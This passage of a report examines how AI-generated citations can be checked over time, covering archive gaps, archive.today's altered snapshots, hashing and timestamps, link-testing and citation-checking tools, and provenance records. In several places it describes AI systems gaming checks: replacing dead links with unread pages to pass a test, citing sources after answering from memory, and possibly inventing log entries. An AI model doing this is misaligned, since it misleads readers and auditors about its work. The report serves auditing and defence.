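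### How do the gaps affect checks on AI?

When publishers restrict archiving, readers can recover fewer sources. Rao and colleagues' test also mislabels more real pages, because it treats a dead link with no snapshot as fabricated.

Suppose an AI system cites 1,000 real news articles, and 100 of them later go offline. If the archive has copies of 60, the test will wrongly label the other 40 as fabricated, which is 4% of the citations. If publishers' restrictions reduce the available copies to 20, the test will mislabel 80, and the system's apparent fabrication rate will double to 8% even though it cited the same articles.

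The same problem could distort comparisons between systems. A system that cites many local newspapers will appear to fabricate more citations than one that cites Wikipedia and government sites, and a system tested in 2026 may look worse than one tested in 2024. If an archive hides copies between two tests of the same links, a link classed as stale in the first test could be classed as fabricated in the second.

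The effect of these restrictions is hard to estimate. They cover a few hundred sites, and publishers that block the archive may also block AI companies, as the Financial Times does, so AI systems may then cite them less. Most of the articles on these sites are still online, so the missing snapshots matter only when an article disappears or changes. But Techdirt counts more than 2,100 newspaper closures in the United States since 2004. The Next Web reports that Wikipedia alone links to over 2.6 million news articles in the Wayback Machine, so its editors depend on these copies.

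Saving an article by hand through Save Page Now may not help, because the request still comes from the Archive's computers and the publisher's server may refuse it. Perma.cc doesn't accept paywalled pages. For years, many people got around both problems by using archive.today.

### The archive that altered its snapshots

Archive.today saves pages on request and can often get past paywalls. It has no connection with the Internet Archive, and nobody has publicly confirmed who runs it. By early 2026, English Wikipedia had about 695,000 links to it on around 400,000 pages, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*.

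In January 2026, archive.today tried to overload the blog of Jani Patokallio, who had written about the possible identity of the archive's operator. It added a script to the page where it tests whether a visitor is human, and the script made visitors' browsers send repeated requests to the blog. A Wikipedia editor raised the matter on February 5, and two days later editors opened a formal discussion about whether to keep linking to the service. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, an article by Mitchsavl in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, describes what followed.

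The main argument for keeping the links was that many sources survived only on archive.today. On February 18, editors found evidence that the operator had altered some archived pages, replacing one of the operator's aliases with Patokallio's name. An editor posted links to archived copies of the altered pages so that others could examine them even if the operator changed the text back. The discussion closed on February 20 with a decision to stop using the site, remove the existing links and eventually blacklist the address.

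Editors found the changes during a debate among more than 200 people about the service's conduct, not through a routine check. The changes involved someone at the centre of that debate. An altered crime statistic in an old local news story would have attracted far less attention.

One editor objected that Wikipedia was abandoning a huge collection because of a single unusual case. Mitchsavl replied that an operator willing to change a few pages during a personal dispute could use a program to change many more. There is no evidence of tampering on that scale, and most of the 695,000 snapshots are probably accurate. But readers can't tell which ones are, because archive.today often had the only record of what the original page said.

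For someone auditing an AI system, an altered snapshot could make an accurate citation look like a misquotation, or an invented quotation look genuine.

Replacing the links will take about 11,600 hours if each one takes a minute. Under Wikipedia's guidance, editors should check each link by hand and delete the archive link if the original page is still online. Otherwise, they should look for a copy elsewhere, for example in archives such as the Wayback Machine or Ghostarchive. Some of the paywalled news articles will probably have no other copy.

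### Outages and closures

On October 9, 2024, a data breach and a flood of hostile traffic took the Internet Archive offline. It returned within a week as a read-only service, so readers could open existing snapshots but couldn't add new ones (Warren, 2024, *The Internet Archive is back as a read-only service after cyberattacks*). Anything that appeared and vanished from the web during that time may have gone unrecorded.

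Smaller interruptions continue. In August 2026, a power failure at a data centre took some of the Archive's services offline overnight, according to the Internet Archive's blog. In September, after users demanded "Fix the Wayback Machine!", the Archive explained that waves of automated traffic had forced it to add new protections. These protections can also block people who are checking sources. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt complained of being locked out after opening two articles. This is only one person's account, but an auditor looking up 113 links could easily resemble a scraper.

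An archive outage usually only delays a check, if the checker recognises the outage. A program that gets no answer from the archive should record that the lookup failed and try again later. If it records "no snapshot" instead, every dead link it tests during the outage will look fabricated.

Closures do more lasting harm. WebCite let authors save the web pages they cited, and some medical journals encouraged its use. It stopped accepting new pages in 2019, and from 2021 its existing copies were unavailable for long periods. During those periods, a footnote that gave only WebCite's short address was useless.

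The Internet Archive is much larger than WebCite, but it is still a single nonprofit, with legal disputes and annual revenue of about $27 million, according to Fines Schlumberger. The German media journalist Martin Fehrensen told DW that relying on one organisation to preserve the web was "the real structural failure". Copies in several places would protect readers against an outage at one of them and make tampering easier to detect.

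### How can anyone show that a copy is unaltered?

The basic tool is a content hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and a changed text should produce a different one.

A toy version of the fingerprint numbers the letters from a = 1 to z = 26, ignores the spaces, multiplies each letter's number by its position in the text and adds up the results. The sum for "Cats eat birds" starts with 3 × 1 for the c, 1 × 2 for the a and 20 × 3 for the t, and comes to 861. "Birds eat cats" comes to 867, so the fingerprint detects a reversal of meaning that three of Jones and colleagues' four similarity measures missed.

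It is easy to change a text without changing this toy hash. For example, "abts eat birds" also gives 861. Real hashes make it impractical to find a second text with the same fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters however long the text is. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", they begin with d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added, they begin with ef537f25. A hash shows that a text has changed but not whether the change matters, and nobody can use it to reconstruct the original.

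A hash is also little use if the archive's operator stores it beside the copy, because anyone who can change the copy can replace the hash too. Someone else has to hold the original hash. If Wikipedia's editors had recorded a hash of the text of each archive.today snapshot when they added the link, a program could have recalculated all 695,000 hashes and listed the snapshots that no longer matched.

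A digital signature also shows who produced a copy. The archive uses a secret key to calculate a code, the signature, from the copy's fingerprint, and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check it. An outsider who alters the copy can't produce a valid signature for the new version without the secret key. But the archive's operator has that key, so a signature would not have stopped the person running archive.today.

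A trusted timestamp deals with that problem by involving an outside organisation. Here is how it would work with the toy hash:

1. On March 1, an archive saves a page that reads "cats eat birds" and calculates the fingerprint 861.
2. The archive sends 861 to an independent timestamping service. The service doesn't need to see the page. It adds the date and time, signs the fingerprint and the time together, and returns the result.
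3. In June, the archive's operator changes the copy to "birds eat cats" and signs the new version.
4. In September, a reader calculates the fingerprint of the copy and gets 867. The March timestamp is for 861, so this can't be the text that the archive had timestamped.

The operator could get a timestamp for 867 too, but an honest service would date it June or later. The operator could also discard the March timestamp and claim it never existed, so it's safer if the reader or another library keeps a copy. If the operator had altered the page before step 2, all the later checks would still pass.

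Archives can build these protections into the files they store. The standard format, WARC, stores each server reply with its address and capture time. A newer format, WACZ, packages WARC files with an index and a list of fingerprints, which the archive can sign and timestamp. Anyone with a copy of the package can then check it without contacting the archive that made it. WebCite has stopped taking new pages, and if an archive closes entirely, a library that kept the package can still show readers the same signed copy.

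These checks cover only the stored files. Some archived pages still load images or scripts from the live web when opened, so what a reader sees can change even if every stored file passes.

### What can a second archive add?

Checking one archive's files cannot show that the archive recorded a page honestly. An encrypted connection lets the archive confirm that the page is coming from the right website, but the archive and the website share the keys that protect the data, so a dishonest archive could later fake a record of the exchange. Websites could prevent this by signing their pages, but hardly any do.

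Comparing copies from separate archives is the best available check on their accuracy. If the Wayback Machine and Perma.cc each captured a page in the same week and the texts match, the operators could have altered the text only by making the same change, independently or together. If the texts differ, someone has to find out why, because the site may have changed between the two visits or sent the two crawlers different versions.

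The comparison should use the article's text rather than a hash of the whole page. Advertisements, visitor codes and the current date often differ between two accurate captures made a minute apart, and any such difference would change the hash.

The copies must also come from separate visits to the original site. A Ghostarchive copy of an archive.today page records what archive.today was showing, so it can reveal a later change to that page but can't confirm what the original article said. The Wayback Machine has added collections from Common Crawl, so a match between the two may be a single capture counted twice.

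| Check | What a match shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The text is the same as when someone recorded the fingerprint | Someone may have replaced the fingerprint as well |
| Signature | The holder of the secret key approved this version | The holder may be dishonest, or someone may have stolen the key |
| Trusted timestamp | This text existed by the stated date | Someone may have altered it before then |
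| Independent archives | Separate visits to the site produced the same text | The site may have shown other visitors something else |

A copy that passes all four checks is very strong evidence that the website sent this text to the archives around that date. It doesn't show that everyone received the same text, or that the text is true.

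## What can AI systems check or record so that their citations stay verifiable?

An AI system can test its links before it answers, cite only pages it has opened, and have another model compare each claim with its source. These checks reduce errors in a new report, but they don't help a reader once a cited page has changed. To keep the citation checkable after that, the software that runs the model has to save the text when the model reads it. A saved passage proves that the model received the text, but not that the claim came from it.

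### Testing links before answering

Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a free 83-line program that requests a web address, looks it up in the Wayback Machine if necessary, and returns one of four labels.

| Label | What the program found |
|---|---|
| LIVE | A status code of 200 |
| DEAD | A 404, and the Wayback Machine has a snapshot |
| LIKELY_HALLUCINATED | A 404, and the Wayback Machine has no snapshot |
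| UNKNOWN | Any other status code, or no connection |

A model can call the program while it works and replace bad links before anyone sees the answer. In a trial, three models answered 435 questions from ExpertQA this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could search and test links in the same turn. Google's developer service didn't allow that combination, so Gemini 2.5 Pro tested the links after writing its answer.

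| Model | Dead links without urlhealth | Dead links with urlhealth | Links labelled UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The last column covers every link a model proposed, including those it later dropped.

The final rates are more informative than the size of the improvement because GPT-5.1's starting rate is odd. It was 16.0%, almost twice the 8.5% the same researchers found for it on the full set of questions, even though urlhealth counts only 404s as dead.

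The final rates also leave out the unknown links. Rao and colleagues used a browser to open a sample of such links from their main experiment, and found that 8.5% of Claude's were dead, 11% of GPT-5.1's and 13.5% of Gemini's. If the same shares apply here, unknown links add about two percentage points, and the true rates are nearer 1.5% for Gemini, 2.5% for Claude and 2.8% for GPT-5.1, which is still a good result for such a simple program.

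urlhealth only helps if the model acts on its labels. In an early test, the smaller GPT-5-nano called urlhealth but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds, 48 apparently invented addresses remained, and 7.5% of the model's final links were dead. Developers can instead use ordinary software to remove or mark any link that fails.

A LIVE label shows only that the server returned a 200. The page may still be a soft 404 or may have drifted. About one in five of the Supreme Court links that returned a 200 no longer led to the cited material. An invented address can also be labelled LIVE if the site returns a 200 for any address.

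Asking a model to get rid of dead links carries a further risk. If the model used a real page that has since gone offline, it can pass the program's check by substituting any working page on the same subject, even one it never read. The trial measured whether links worked, not whether the replacements supported the sentences. For a link labelled DEAD, a better repair is to keep the original address and add the snapshot, after checking that the snapshot contains the evidence.

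### Citing only the pages a system opened

Rao and colleagues recommend going further and letting a system cite only the pages it visited. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which presents a method for training deep research agents, implements a version of this rule. Each search result gets an ID beginning with S, and each page the agent successfully opens gets an ID beginning with W. The agent may cite only W IDs, so citations to search results, failed visits or made-up IDs are invalid.

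If the agent cites a source by an ID such as "W3", it never has to write the address. The software can fill in the address from its own log and reject any ID that isn't there, which prevents both invented addresses and copying errors.

Limiting citations to addresses in a system's search results would affect few links. Amani and colleagues analysed 171,264 conversations that 613 users of four chatbots had donated. About 5% of the addresses that ChatGPT and Claude cited had not appeared in their search results, compared with less than 1% for Grok and none for DeepSeek. Requiring the system to open each page it cites would probably affect more links, because a system can cite a search result after seeing only an excerpt.

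Amani and colleagues also applied Rao and colleagues' test for invented links and labelled 1–2% of the citations as hallucinated, including some that came from search results. The ones from search results were more likely real pages that had gone offline without being archived, which is another reason to keep a log of what the search returned.

Evaluators can use the same log. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, requires a list of every address an agent visited. If a task requires source links, the evaluator checks that they appear in the browsing history. It also downloads the visited pages and checks whether the agent could have found its information there. But a page can change between the agent's visit and the download, so an agent that reported the page accurately could fail. Saving the page's text during the visit would prevent this.

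A drawback of the rule is that it steers a system away from paywalled journals and towards sources that are free to open. A successful visit may also return only a bot check or an empty frame, so the software has to check the text as well as the status code.

It also doesn't make a system cite everything it relied on. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and looked for support in the cited pages, then in the search results the answers had not cited. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in uncited results. Someone who opened every link in an answer would not find the evidence for those claims, although the system had retrieved it.

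At least 15 to 20% of claims had no support in any retrieved page and may have come from the model's memory. In ChatGPT's answers, an AI judge rated these claims 2.84 out of 5 on average for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them.

### Can another model check the sources?

An automatic checker can test whether a reference exists or whether it supports the claim, and the two kinds of tool are easy to confuse. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a checker for references to academic papers. It extracts the title, authors, venue and year from a reference, then looks for the paper first among those it has already verified, then on the web, and finally in scholarly sources such as Google Scholar. A judge model compares the reference with the search results. The system doesn't check whether the paper supports the sentence that cites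 it.

CiteAudit correctly classified 94.9% of 3,356 references from real manuscripts. It caught 444 of the 467 faulty references, including real papers cited with the wrong author or venue. It also flagged 149 of the 2,889 correct ones, so one flag in four was a false alarm. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about two references in a report with 40 correct ones.

A general model did the same job much less well. GPT-5.2 scored 96.5% on references that the researchers had altered but only 55.9% on the real-world set, where it rejected almost half of the correct references. A checker's score on artificial errors is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms an editor will see.

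Database lookups alone are not enough to verify citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that its automatic lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because the lookup couldn't tell a nonexistent work from one missing from its sources. The 31,980 citations that the lookup failed to confirm went to an AI judge that could search the web and open pages.

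*SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) checks whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. The program splits the source into 512-character pieces and retrieves up to 15 by meaning and 15 by matching words. It keeps the three most relevant, and a language model then labels the citation supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain.

Other papers quote SemanticCite's accuracy as 84%, but that is a weighted score. Haan numbered the labels from 3 for supported down to 0 for uncertain and gave partial credit for near misses:

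weighted accuracy = 1 − (total distance between predicted and correct labels) ÷ (3 × number of citations)

Labelling a supported citation "partially supported" loses a third of a point. On a test set with no uncertain cases, a program that labelled everything "partially supported" would score at least 67%, while SemanticCite's plain accuracy was 66%.

Haan describes most of the errors as near misses. Judging by the two scores, the average error was about one and a half steps, so between 23% and 46% of the errors were off by more than one step. The test also had only 112 examples, and GPT-4.1 supplied the answers treated as correct, so it measured agreement with another model rather than with people.

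In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) first asked GPT-4o to judge citations that human authors had chosen. It never accepted a wrong paper, but it recognised only 16–17% of the right ones from their abstracts and 36–38% from the full text. Even at 38%, it would reject about 25 of 40 sound citations. GPT-4o is now old, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's rejection as proof of an error.

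CiteGuard takes a passage with its citation removed and searches for the missing paper. It found the paper the author had cited 68.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for people. These figures measure only matches with the author's choice, and several papers may support the same sentence.

In more recent studies, agreement between AI checkers and human judges varies widely. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), where models backed clinical claims with word-for-word quotations, the judge model agreed with each of two annotators on about 90% of 70 pairs. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports 80 to 95% agreement on whether a source supported a claim. But the legal checker in *GANDR* (2026) chose the same label as law-trained annotators only 45.8% of the time. It had four labels to choose from, and it often agreed with the annotators that support was weak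 but not on the kind of fault.

These studies differ too much to rank fairly, but a checker probably does best with a short quotation and a simple question. A person can also review its verdicts more quickly that way. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the saved source by matching the characters, without any AI judgement.

Citations that pass a model's check also need some review. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims, and their verdicts on whether each claim was fully supported matched the model's 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the researcher did not consider fully supported. Someone who reads only the flagged citations will miss these claims.

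Any tool that checks whether a source supports a claim needs access to the source. SemanticCite falls back on the abstract if it can't get the full paper, and an abstract may omit an important qualification. Rao and colleagues report that in a study by Li and colleagues, accuracy was nearly perfect for open papers but fell to between 66% and 80% for papers behind a paywall. It therefore makes sense to check each sentence as soon as the system has written it, against the text the system has just read.

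### What should a provenance record contain?

A provenance record is a stored account of which source a system read, when it read it and what the source said. In the earlier example, an assistant cited the US health agency's vaccine page on November 20, 2025, using a copy from early November, before the agency rewrote the page. A useful record of that citation would look like this:

| Entry | Example | Why someone would need it |
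|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant's sentence about vaccines and autism | To know what to check |
| Address | The requested address and the one it redirected to | To find other snapshots |
| Times | Read on November 20, from a copy saved on November 3 | To explain why the live page disagreed |
| Passage | The agency's exact words, with the surrounding paragraphs | To judge whether they support the claim |
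| Content hash | A fingerprint of the page's full text | To detect later changes |
| Stored copy | The saved page and where to find it | To read the source if the live page is gone |

The dates in the third row would have settled the dispute in that example, where a snapshot from the day of the answer seemed to prove the assistant wrong.

The main AI companies already give developers some of this information, though readers usually see only a link. Anthropic's tools can return a short excerpt or the full text of a page, and OpenAI's search tool can list the sources it consulted. Google returns "grounding metadata" that links an answer to its sources, but some of those links soon expire. Developers who want a lasting record have to save these details themselves.

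Anthropic's search excerpts are about one sentence long. An excerpt this short may be enough to check a date or a number, but it can easily leave out a qualification in the next sentence.

Keeping fuller records is practical at a large scale. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) collected about 750,000 citations from AI search products and saved the cited pages during collection. A program extracted the readable text from each page and calculated a hash of that text, which made it possible to detect a change without comparing whole pages. The program could not capture pages that blocked it, and the text extractor could not process PDFs or videos.

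*K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an open-source research assistant, reports that a survey of the field found no shared scheme for what an agent should record. Two existing standards could help.

PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a general vocabulary for describing where things come from. It has terms for things, activities, the people or programs responsible, and the relations between them. In the vaccine example, a PROV record could state that the assistant's search "used" the page text of November 3 and that the answer "was derived from" it. If different companies used PROV, their records would have the same structure, and one auditing program could read them all. But PROV doesn't require anyone to save the page, and it can't show that a statement in the record is true.

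C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, adds a signature that, according to *AI Identity* (2026), ties content to the agent that produced it and reveals tampering. If an AI company signed a report together with its source records, a reader could confirm that the company had issued both and that nobody had changed them since, but not that the records were true.

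Neither standard can supply information that a source's publisher never gave. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) points out that web pages have no standard way to declare their origin or how much of the work a person did. A record can therefore preserve an AI-written page perfectly without showing that an AI wrote it.

### Did the source produce the claim?

A model can cite a source that supports its claim even if it didn't use that source to produce the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their example, a model answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" from memory, then looks through the retrieved documents and cites one that agrees. The citation is correct because the document supports the sentence, but it isn't faithful because the sentence didn't come from the document.

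Whether an assistant worked from a source or attached it afterward matters less to a reader who only wants to know if the claim is true, but much more when sources change. If an assistant had written from memory in December 2025 that the US health agency says vaccines do not cause autism, then cited the agency's page without reading it properly, the link would have led to a page that said otherwise. A system that worked from the page would have detected the new wording.

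Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed to answer from retrieved documents.

1. The model answered a question from five documents and cited them.
2. The researchers copied a few words that the model had supported with a citation, typically two to four, and added them to another document.
3. The model answered the question again.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered document.

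The model cited the altered document 57% of the time when that document was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time when it was a random document. Both figures apply to documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. The experiment did not measure the share of ordinary citations that a model adds afterwards, although the paper's abstract states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and others have repeated this.

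Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared each result with a run in which they planted nothing. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web text. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. After the researchers added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

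They also tested three agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, though the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than seven percentage points.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for their results. The altered passage contained the words of the claim, so a model that cited it may simply have followed the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation was the better one. Both experiments show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but they don't measure how often this happens in normal use.

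A provenance record shows which text the model received, but not what the model did with it. A PROV statement that an answer "was derived from" a page may therefore be only an assumption. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that to establish faithfulness, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings as well as its inputs and outputs.

A good record can still help an auditor test whether a model used the page it cited. Wallat and colleagues reason that if someone changes the relevant fact in a cited document, a faithful model should change its answer or rely on other evidence. An auditor with the saved text could change "20,000 genes" to "30,000 genes" and run the model again. If the model still wrote 20,000 and cited the altered page, the number must have come from somewhere else. If it wrote 30,000, that would show that the model can follow the page, but not that it did so the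 first time. The test also requires the same version of the model, which the company may have retired.

### Which remedy catches which failure?

| Remedy | Fabrication | Loss | Drift | Lack of support | Citation added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link check before answering | Most invented addresses | Only pages already gone | No | No | No |
| Citing only opened pages | Yes, if software enforces it | Only pages already gone | No | No | No, since a model can open a page and still write from memory |
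| Automatic support check | Yes, if it must find the source first | No | No | Many cases, with some false alarms | No |
| Saved passage, hash and copy | Yes, if the software saves what it receives | Yes, while the copy survives | Yes | Lets a person or program check at any time | No |
| Rerunning the model with an altered source | No | No | No | No | Some cases |

Of these remedies, only the saved copy helps when a cited page later disappears or changes. But saving a copy doesn't make the citations any better, so a company could keep a perfect record of a report full of unsupported claims. A workable system needs several of these remedies together.

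### One workflow for a report with 40 citations

1. As the agent opens each page, the application around it saves the text, the address, the time and a hash. It discards bot checks and empty pages.
2. The agent cites passages by ID. Software fills in the addresses, rejects any ID without a saved page, and confirms that each quotation matches the saved text.
3. Software tests the 40 links and asks a public archive to save each page. It compares the public copy with the text that the agent read and notes any difference.
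4. A second model compares each claim with its saved passage and flags those it considers unsupported or doubtful.
5. A person reads every flagged passage, every passage behind an important decision, and a random few of the rest.
6. The application gets an outside timestamp for the finished record and gives the user a copy.

Only the fifth step requires a person. Suppose eight of the 40 claims are unsound, which is close to the error rate of OpenAI's deep research agent on DRBench. If the second model catches 80% of the unsound claims and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, it will flag about ten claims, six of them correctly. One or two unsound claims will remain among the other 30. The 80% and 10% are assumptions, and a developer should measure the actual rates on reports of the same kind.

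The person might then read 20 passages, the ten flagged ones and ten others. At three minutes each, that takes an hour, though difficult sources could take much longer. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of errors in deep research reports, each annotation task took about ten minutes, and the annotators earned $35 an hour. If each passage took that long, reading 20 would take 3 hours and 20 minutes and cost about $117 at that pay. Reading all 40 would cost about $233.

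The automatic steps are fast and cheap by comparison. Shi and colleagues' checker took about 11 seconds for ten references, so 40 would take about 45 seconds. Its main model cost $0.50 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of input and $3 per million of output. At those prices, checking the whole report would cost about eight cents if the second model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 200 for each claim. Even with a model ten times as expensive, the check would cost less than paying an annotator for two minutes.

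Storage isn't a serious obstacle either. If the readable text of a page takes up 50 kilobytes, the text of 40 cited pages takes up two megabytes. Complete copies of those pages, with images, might take up 100 megabytes. A full audit should also cover what the system found but did not cite. In Amani and colleagues' data, ChatGPT cited 13% of its search results and Claude 20%, so a report with 40 citations might have 200 to 300 results behind it. The text of all those results would still take up less than 20 megabytes.

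### Copyright and privacy

Copyright limits how much of a source a company can show, though the company may be able to keep more. *CiteChoice* (2026), a study of how AI search systems choose their citations, published hashes of its source texts but withheld the pages themselves, which were held under licence. Anyone who obtains the same text can hash it and confirm that it matches.

This works only while the original text is available, so someone has to keep a copy of any source that may drift. A reasonable compromise is to show readers the short passage that supports the claim and keep the full page privately for auditors, though courts might not accept this everywhere. The company would also need a policy on who can ask to see the private copies.

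Privacy may be a harder problem than copyright. A list of the pages an assistant read can reveal that its user has an illness or is planning a divorce. The search queries can reveal even more, because chatbots draw on the conversation history to write them, as Amani and colleagues found. Asking a public archive to save a page could expose a private document if anyone with the address can open it. The third step of the workflow should therefore skip pages that need a login or have an address unique to the user.

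Deleting records protects users but removes the evidence needed to check citations. Amani and colleagues promised to delete their donated conversations within three years of finishing the study. That is sensible, but auditors would have no conversations to examine afterward. A company could store the source pages separately from the conversations, so that it can delete users' questions early and keep the pages and their hashes for longer.

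### Who keeps the record?

A record is weak evidence if the system under review wrote it, because a model that can invent a citation can also invent a log entry stating that it read the source. In K-Dense BYOK, the application rather than the agent observes the files and writes the record. The entries form a hash chain. Each one includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks its link to the next.

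This system still has a gap when the main agent hands work to a specialist agent. The application doesn't monitor that work as it happens, so it has to reconstruct it from the specialist's own record. It fingerprints the files when it collects them, which may be some time after the specialist wrote them. A later match proves only that a file hasn't changed since it was collected, as *K-Dense BYOK* acknowledges, but a mismatch is still conclusive evidence of a change.

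If the application keeps the record instead of the agent, the record is protected from the model's mistakes but not from a dishonest company, which runs both and could rewrite the whole chain and recalculate every fingerprint. As with an archive, an outside timestamp guards against this only if someone else keeps it, so the last step of the workflow gives the user a copy.

Leaving a page out of the record is harder to detect than changing one. If the application never recorded a page that contradicted the report, every hash and signature would still be valid. An auditor could look for omissions by comparing the record with the search provider's log or with the AI company's bills for searches. When the AI company also runs the search engine, as Google does, the auditor has no independent log to compare the record with.
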